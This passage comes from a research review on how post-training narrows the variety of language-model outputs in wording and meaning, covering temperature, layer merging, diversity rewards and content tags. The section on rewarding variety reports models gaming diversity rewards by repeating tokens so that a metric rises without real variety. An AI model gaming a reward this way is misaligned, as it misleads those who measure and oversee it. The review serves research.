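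Saha and colleagues compared models trained with RLVR to distilled models, which had learned by SFT on another model's worked solutions. In two model families, RLVR started from the distilled model. In the other two, RLVR and distillation both started from the same base model, so those comparisons don't isolate the effect of adding RLVR.

In all four families, the RLVR model had stronger preferences between steps with different meanings. In three of them, it also had significantly stronger preferences between different wordings of the same step. The change was larger for meaning than for wording in every family except Qwen3-8B, where the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

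Two steps with different meanings also use different words, so a preference between them can reflect wording as well as mathematics. But the effect was stronger for pairs with different meanings, which suggests that RLVR narrowed the choice of approach too.

On a broader set of 10,000 pairs, H fell in at least 95% of pairs in every family, by an average of between 0.006 and 0.035. These changes look tiny, but averaging over tokens makes strong preferences look weak. Suppose one step has an average probability of 0.5 per token and another has 0.4. H is 0.687, close to its maximum, yet over twenty tokens the model is about 87 times as likely to write the first step as the second ((0.5/0.4)²⁰).

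In a separate test, Saha and colleagues sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 partial solutions and had a language model group those with the same meaning. After RLVR, Qwen3-8B produced 2.3 fewer groups on average and Gemma 3 12B produced 8.0 fewer. This is evidence that the range of meanings narrowed, though the counts depend on the grouping model's decisions. Two of the researchers checked 100 of those decisions and found five errors.

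Maze tasks removed wording as a factor, because a model could answer only with moves up, down, left or right. RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 7.6% to 13.0%, but the model's attempts covered fewer parts of the mazes. With illegal moves blocked, the distilled model reached 62.6% and the RLVR model only 39.2%. RLVR helped the model avoid walls but also made it less likely to try other legal routes.

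These findings are consistent with the small rise in embedding distance in Think, because Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning and compared only final answers. A model could rely on fewer approaches while its final explanations stay equally varied. Saha and colleagues tested only mathematics and mazes, where a checker can identify a correct answer, so their results don't show that preference tuning narrows the choice of plots or opinions in the same way.

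## Whether wording and meaning can be changed separately

When a model's scores for variety in wording and variety in meaning both fall after preference tuning, the model may have lost both kinds of variety, or both scores may reflect the same loss. Researchers can test this by changing one thing and checking which scores move. If only the wording score moves, the two scores are at least partly separable. Even then, preference tuning could lower both scores through a single cause.

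### Raising the temperature

Temperature is the easiest thing to change because it needs no training. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1:

p_T(token) ∝ p(token)^(1/T)

If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33 at a temperature of 2, and 0.94 and 0.06 at a temperature of 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely token.

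In the story tests by Guo and colleagues, higher temperatures made the vocabulary more varied but didn't consistently change the meaning. Syntactic diversity fluctuated within a narrow range for most models and fell for OLMo and Falcon.

Two other changes affected only form. Storing the weights of Qwen 2.5 models in 4 bits instead of 16 lowered lexical and syntactic diversity but left semantic diversity unchanged. Increasing the model size from 0.5 billion parameters (the smallest of these models) to 32 billion raised lexical diversity and also left semantic diversity unchanged.

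These results all pool one story per prompt, so differences between prompts keep the content varied even at temperature zero and make a change in meaning hard to detect. With a single prompt, a model at temperature zero repeats one answer, so wording and meaning both start with no variety. *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka, 2026) sampled ten translations or summaries of each text and found that higher temperatures generally increased per-input diversity. Quality held up until about T = 1, then dropped sharply. Temperature therefore changes vocabulary separately from meaning across prompts, but much less clearly within one prompt.

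When an answer is a single word, a new word usually means a new idea. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) asked models for word associations 100 times. At T = 2, Mistral gave an average of 33.8 different answers, Llama 27.5 and Qwen only 2.6, compared with 38.4 for people. A higher temperature can bring out other ideas only if the model already gives them some probability. If one word has a probability of 0.9999 and the only alternative has 0.0001, the model will still produce the first word 99% of the time at T = 2.

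Very high temperatures can raise a model's score for variety of wording while lowering its score for variety of meaning. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had three copies of a model talk to one another for 200 rounds with no set topic. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 multiplied the number of different words by about 36 for Phi-4 and 21 for GPT-4-mini. The same change reduced the embedding distance between separate conversations from 0.45 to 0.02 for Phi-4 and from 0.27 to 0.04 for GPT-4-mini.

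These figures may reflect incoherent text rather than varied wording around a repeated meaning. Much of the text at T = 2 was a jumble of word fragments, code and several languages. Each fragment counts as a new word, and the embedding model may place all such jumbles close together. At intermediate temperatures, where the text was more coherent, meaning generally moved further from where each conversation had started than at the lowest or highest temperature.

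### Joining the layers of two models

Sumita and colleagues' main experiment changed the model itself. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below, and the top of the stack produces the probabilities for the next token. Tuning changes the weights in the layers but not their number or shape, so part of a tuned model can be joined to part of its base model.

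Earlier research had linked the lower layers of Llama 2 to the meanings of words and the upper layers to predicting the next token. From this, Sumita and colleagues hypothesized that variety in wording depends more on the lower layers and variety in meaning more on the upper ones. They built each merged model as follows:

1. Choose a split point i in a model with L layers.
2. Take layers 1 to i from the tuned model.
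3. Take layers i + 1 to L from the base model.
4. Join the two parts and generate text without any further training.

They did this at every possible split point for the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 (32 layers, so 31 merged models) and Qwen 2.5 (28 layers, so 27). Each model translated Japanese into English, summarized news articles, wrote stories and continued dialogues, with 500 inputs per task and ten outputs per input. Reversed Self-BLEU measured variety in wording, and embedding distance measured variety in meaning.

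As the share of tuned layers grew, embedding distance generally moved from the base model's level towards the tuned model's. Qwen's stories were an exception, because some merged models scored above the base model. On many tasks, some merged models also had more varied wording than either of the models they came from. This happened at only 2 split points for Llama 2's dialogues but at 25 of 31 for its stories, and mostly when the tuned part was small or medium-sized. Replacing the base model's lowest layers with tuned ones could therefore make wording more varied while generally making meaning less varied.

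Sumita and colleagues then reversed the order, putting the base model's layers at the bottom and the tuned model's on top. At the same split point, Llama 2 models in the original order had significantly more varied wording than reversed ones in 27 to 30 of 31 cases, depending on the task. For Qwen, this was true in 22 to 26 of 27 cases on three tasks, but in only 9 of 27 on translation. On every task, some reversed models had less varied wording than the tuned model.

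This difference depends on which end of the stack comes from which model, and the number of layers taken from each can't explain it. In the original order, a low split point gives a mostly base model and a high one a mostly tuned model, yet for Llama 2, wording was more varied in this order than in the reversed one at nearly every split point.

That still doesn't show that wording depends on the lower layers. If those layers set the variety of wording, a merged model with tuned lower layers should vary its wording about as much as the tuned model does, not more than both originals. Another possible explanation is that the base model's upper layers spread probability over more words, and spread it further when they receive unfamiliar input from tuned layers. Variety in wording would then depend heavily on the upper layers.

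The evidence that meaning depends on the upper layers is weaker still. In both orders, embedding distance approached that of whichever model supplied more layers, which would also happen if position didn't matter. A fairer test would compare the two orders at layer 16 of Llama 2, where each model supplies half the layers. Sumita and colleagues count the significant differences between the two orders for wording but give no such count for meaning. As a next step, they suggest replacing a fixed number of layers at different depths.

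Every model also received plain text without a chat template, which is unusual for tuned models. This is probably why the tuned Qwen model translated and summarized worse than its base model. Yun and colleagues found that removing the template usually raises embedding distance, so the tuned models may have looked more varied here than they do in normal use. Sumita and colleagues measured quality only for translations and summaries, so some of the extra variety in story wording could come from worse writing. The tuned models had also been through SFT, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

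### Rewarding variety

If meaning is separable from wording, training might be able to restore it directly. Kong and colleagues tried this with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. At each step of a conversation, the model wrote six candidate messages, and training favoured those least similar to what had come before:

r = 0.7 · log(1 − s_recent + ε) + 0.3 · log(1 − s_early + ε)

Here s_recent is the similarity to the previous two rounds and to the other speakers' current messages, s_early is the similarity to the first three rounds, and ε is a small constant that prevents taking the logarithm of zero. A penalty discouraged the model from moving too far from its starting point, but the reward did not measure whether a message made sense.

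Of the thirteen kinds of change Kong and colleagues tried, only this one significantly raised the embedding distance between separate conversations, by 0.26. But the transcripts had degenerated into nonsense. One consisted largely of variants of "next step" in English and Chinese, while another kept returning to "mathematical" and scraps of code. The conversations were far apart only because each repeated different tokens. Embedding distance rose even though the number of different words stopped growing early.

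Within each conversation, distance from the first ten rounds also rose, by 0.40. When Kong and colleagues measured from the second ten rounds instead, the gain was 0.09 and no longer significant. The model had moved away from its starting point once and then changed little.

Other methods combine a reward for variety with one for quality. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) rewards sets of answers whose embeddings span a large volume. For two answers, the volume is the area of the parallelogram formed by their vectors, √(1 − cos²), which rises from 0.44 to 0.87 as their cosine similarity falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The paper reports higher semantic diversity with no loss of quality. However, embeddings can move apart because the ideas changed or because the style did, and measuring quality doesn't show which happened.

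*Creative Priming* (2026) checked for this problem by measuring style separately. DARLING, one of the methods it tested, rewards diversity during training. It made answers longer, doubled the use of lists and caused the largest shift in function words such as "the" and "of", so much of its gain in embedding distance was probably stylistic. The paper's own method changed function words least, and the paper interprets this as a sign that content changed more than style. This evidence is indirect because stable function words don't show that an answer contains a new idea.

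*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* avoids using word counts or embeddings as rewards because a model can learn to exploit them. Instead, a model judge labels the genre, style and tone of several stories written for one prompt. Training rewards an even spread across the labels, as well as different names for characters and places. A story earns this diversity reward only if its quality reaches a threshold τ:

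R = R_quality, if R_quality < τ
R = R_quality + R_diversity, otherwise

Embedding distance also rose, although training didn't reward it, which is stronger evidence than a rise in the score a model was trained to increase. But the gain isn't necessarily in content, because style and tone concern how a story is told, and a model can change names without changing the plot.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, suggests that some repetition remains even after training meant to preserve diversity. Stories from a model trained this way still varied little in their emotional arc (how feelings rise and fall) and their type of opening. Like the repeated plots that Xu and colleagues found, a repeated arc can go unnoticed when the wording varies.

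The paper's preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward. Since RLHF can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in odds, even a slight preference for hopeful endings could make them much more common. Rewarding varied vocabulary or settings wouldn't remove that advantage, because a story can end hopefully with any vocabulary and in almost any setting.

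### Choosing the content before the words

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, a study by researchers at Apple and two universities, separated content from wording inside the model. They treat writing as two choices:

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z), over all possible contents z

R is the probability of choosing content z for prompt x, and Q is the probability of expressing that content as text y. They correspond to the two parts of the earlier entropy split, meaning and wording given the meaning. Springer and colleagues argue that SFT should improve Q but leave R much as it was after pretraining. Ordinary SFT changes both, so the model also learns the narrow range of content in its training examples.

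To keep R broad, the researchers had another model tag each passage of the pretraining text with details such as its topic, location and people. The new model learned to write the tags first and then the passage. During SFT, each example answer came with tags, but the model wasn't trained to predict them, apart from a small adjustment to keep their format stable. Given a prompt, the finished model writes its own tags and then an answer that matches them.

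The test used stories beginning "Once upon a time". A model judge labeled each story with one word for each of eight attributes, including genre, location, main character and narrative structure. The table gives the entropy of those labels, averaged over the attributes. Higher values mean more varied stories.

| Model | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
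| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| SFT with tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| SFT with tags, but none written before the story | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

In the largest model, the tags recovered about 85% of the variety that ordinary SFT had removed, compared with 73% and 56% in the smaller models. Average accuracy on nine reasoning and knowledge tests was almost the same with and without the method (62.3% and 62.4% for the largest model).

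The last two rows compare the same trained model writing stories with and without tags. Without tags, its stories were about as uniform as those of a model with ordinary SFT. After SFT, the model could still write about a wide range of things, but it did so only when it chose the content in a separate step.

Springer and colleagues also trained models on about 200,000 short stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. With ordinary SFT, models trained on more topics wrote stories on a wider range of topics. This effect was much weaker with tags. The results support Karouzos and colleagues' explanation for Olmo 3, that narrow SFT data can narrow a model's answers.

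Springer and colleagues also measured published Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, and found that larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger tuned models wrote less varied ones. Guo and colleagues saw no change in semantic diversity with size in Qwen 2.5, but they compared stories written for different prompts. Springer and colleagues used the same opening each time.

The tagging experiments tested SFT, not preference tuning. They show that the variety of content can change a great deal while accuracy stays the same, but they did not measure whether wording changed too. The measure of content may also favour the method, because the same Qwen model wrote the tags and judged the stories, and both the tags and the judge's labels covered characters and places. Some of the recovered variety could therefore be familiar plots with new names and settings. Comparing the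 stories' emotional arcs might reveal this.
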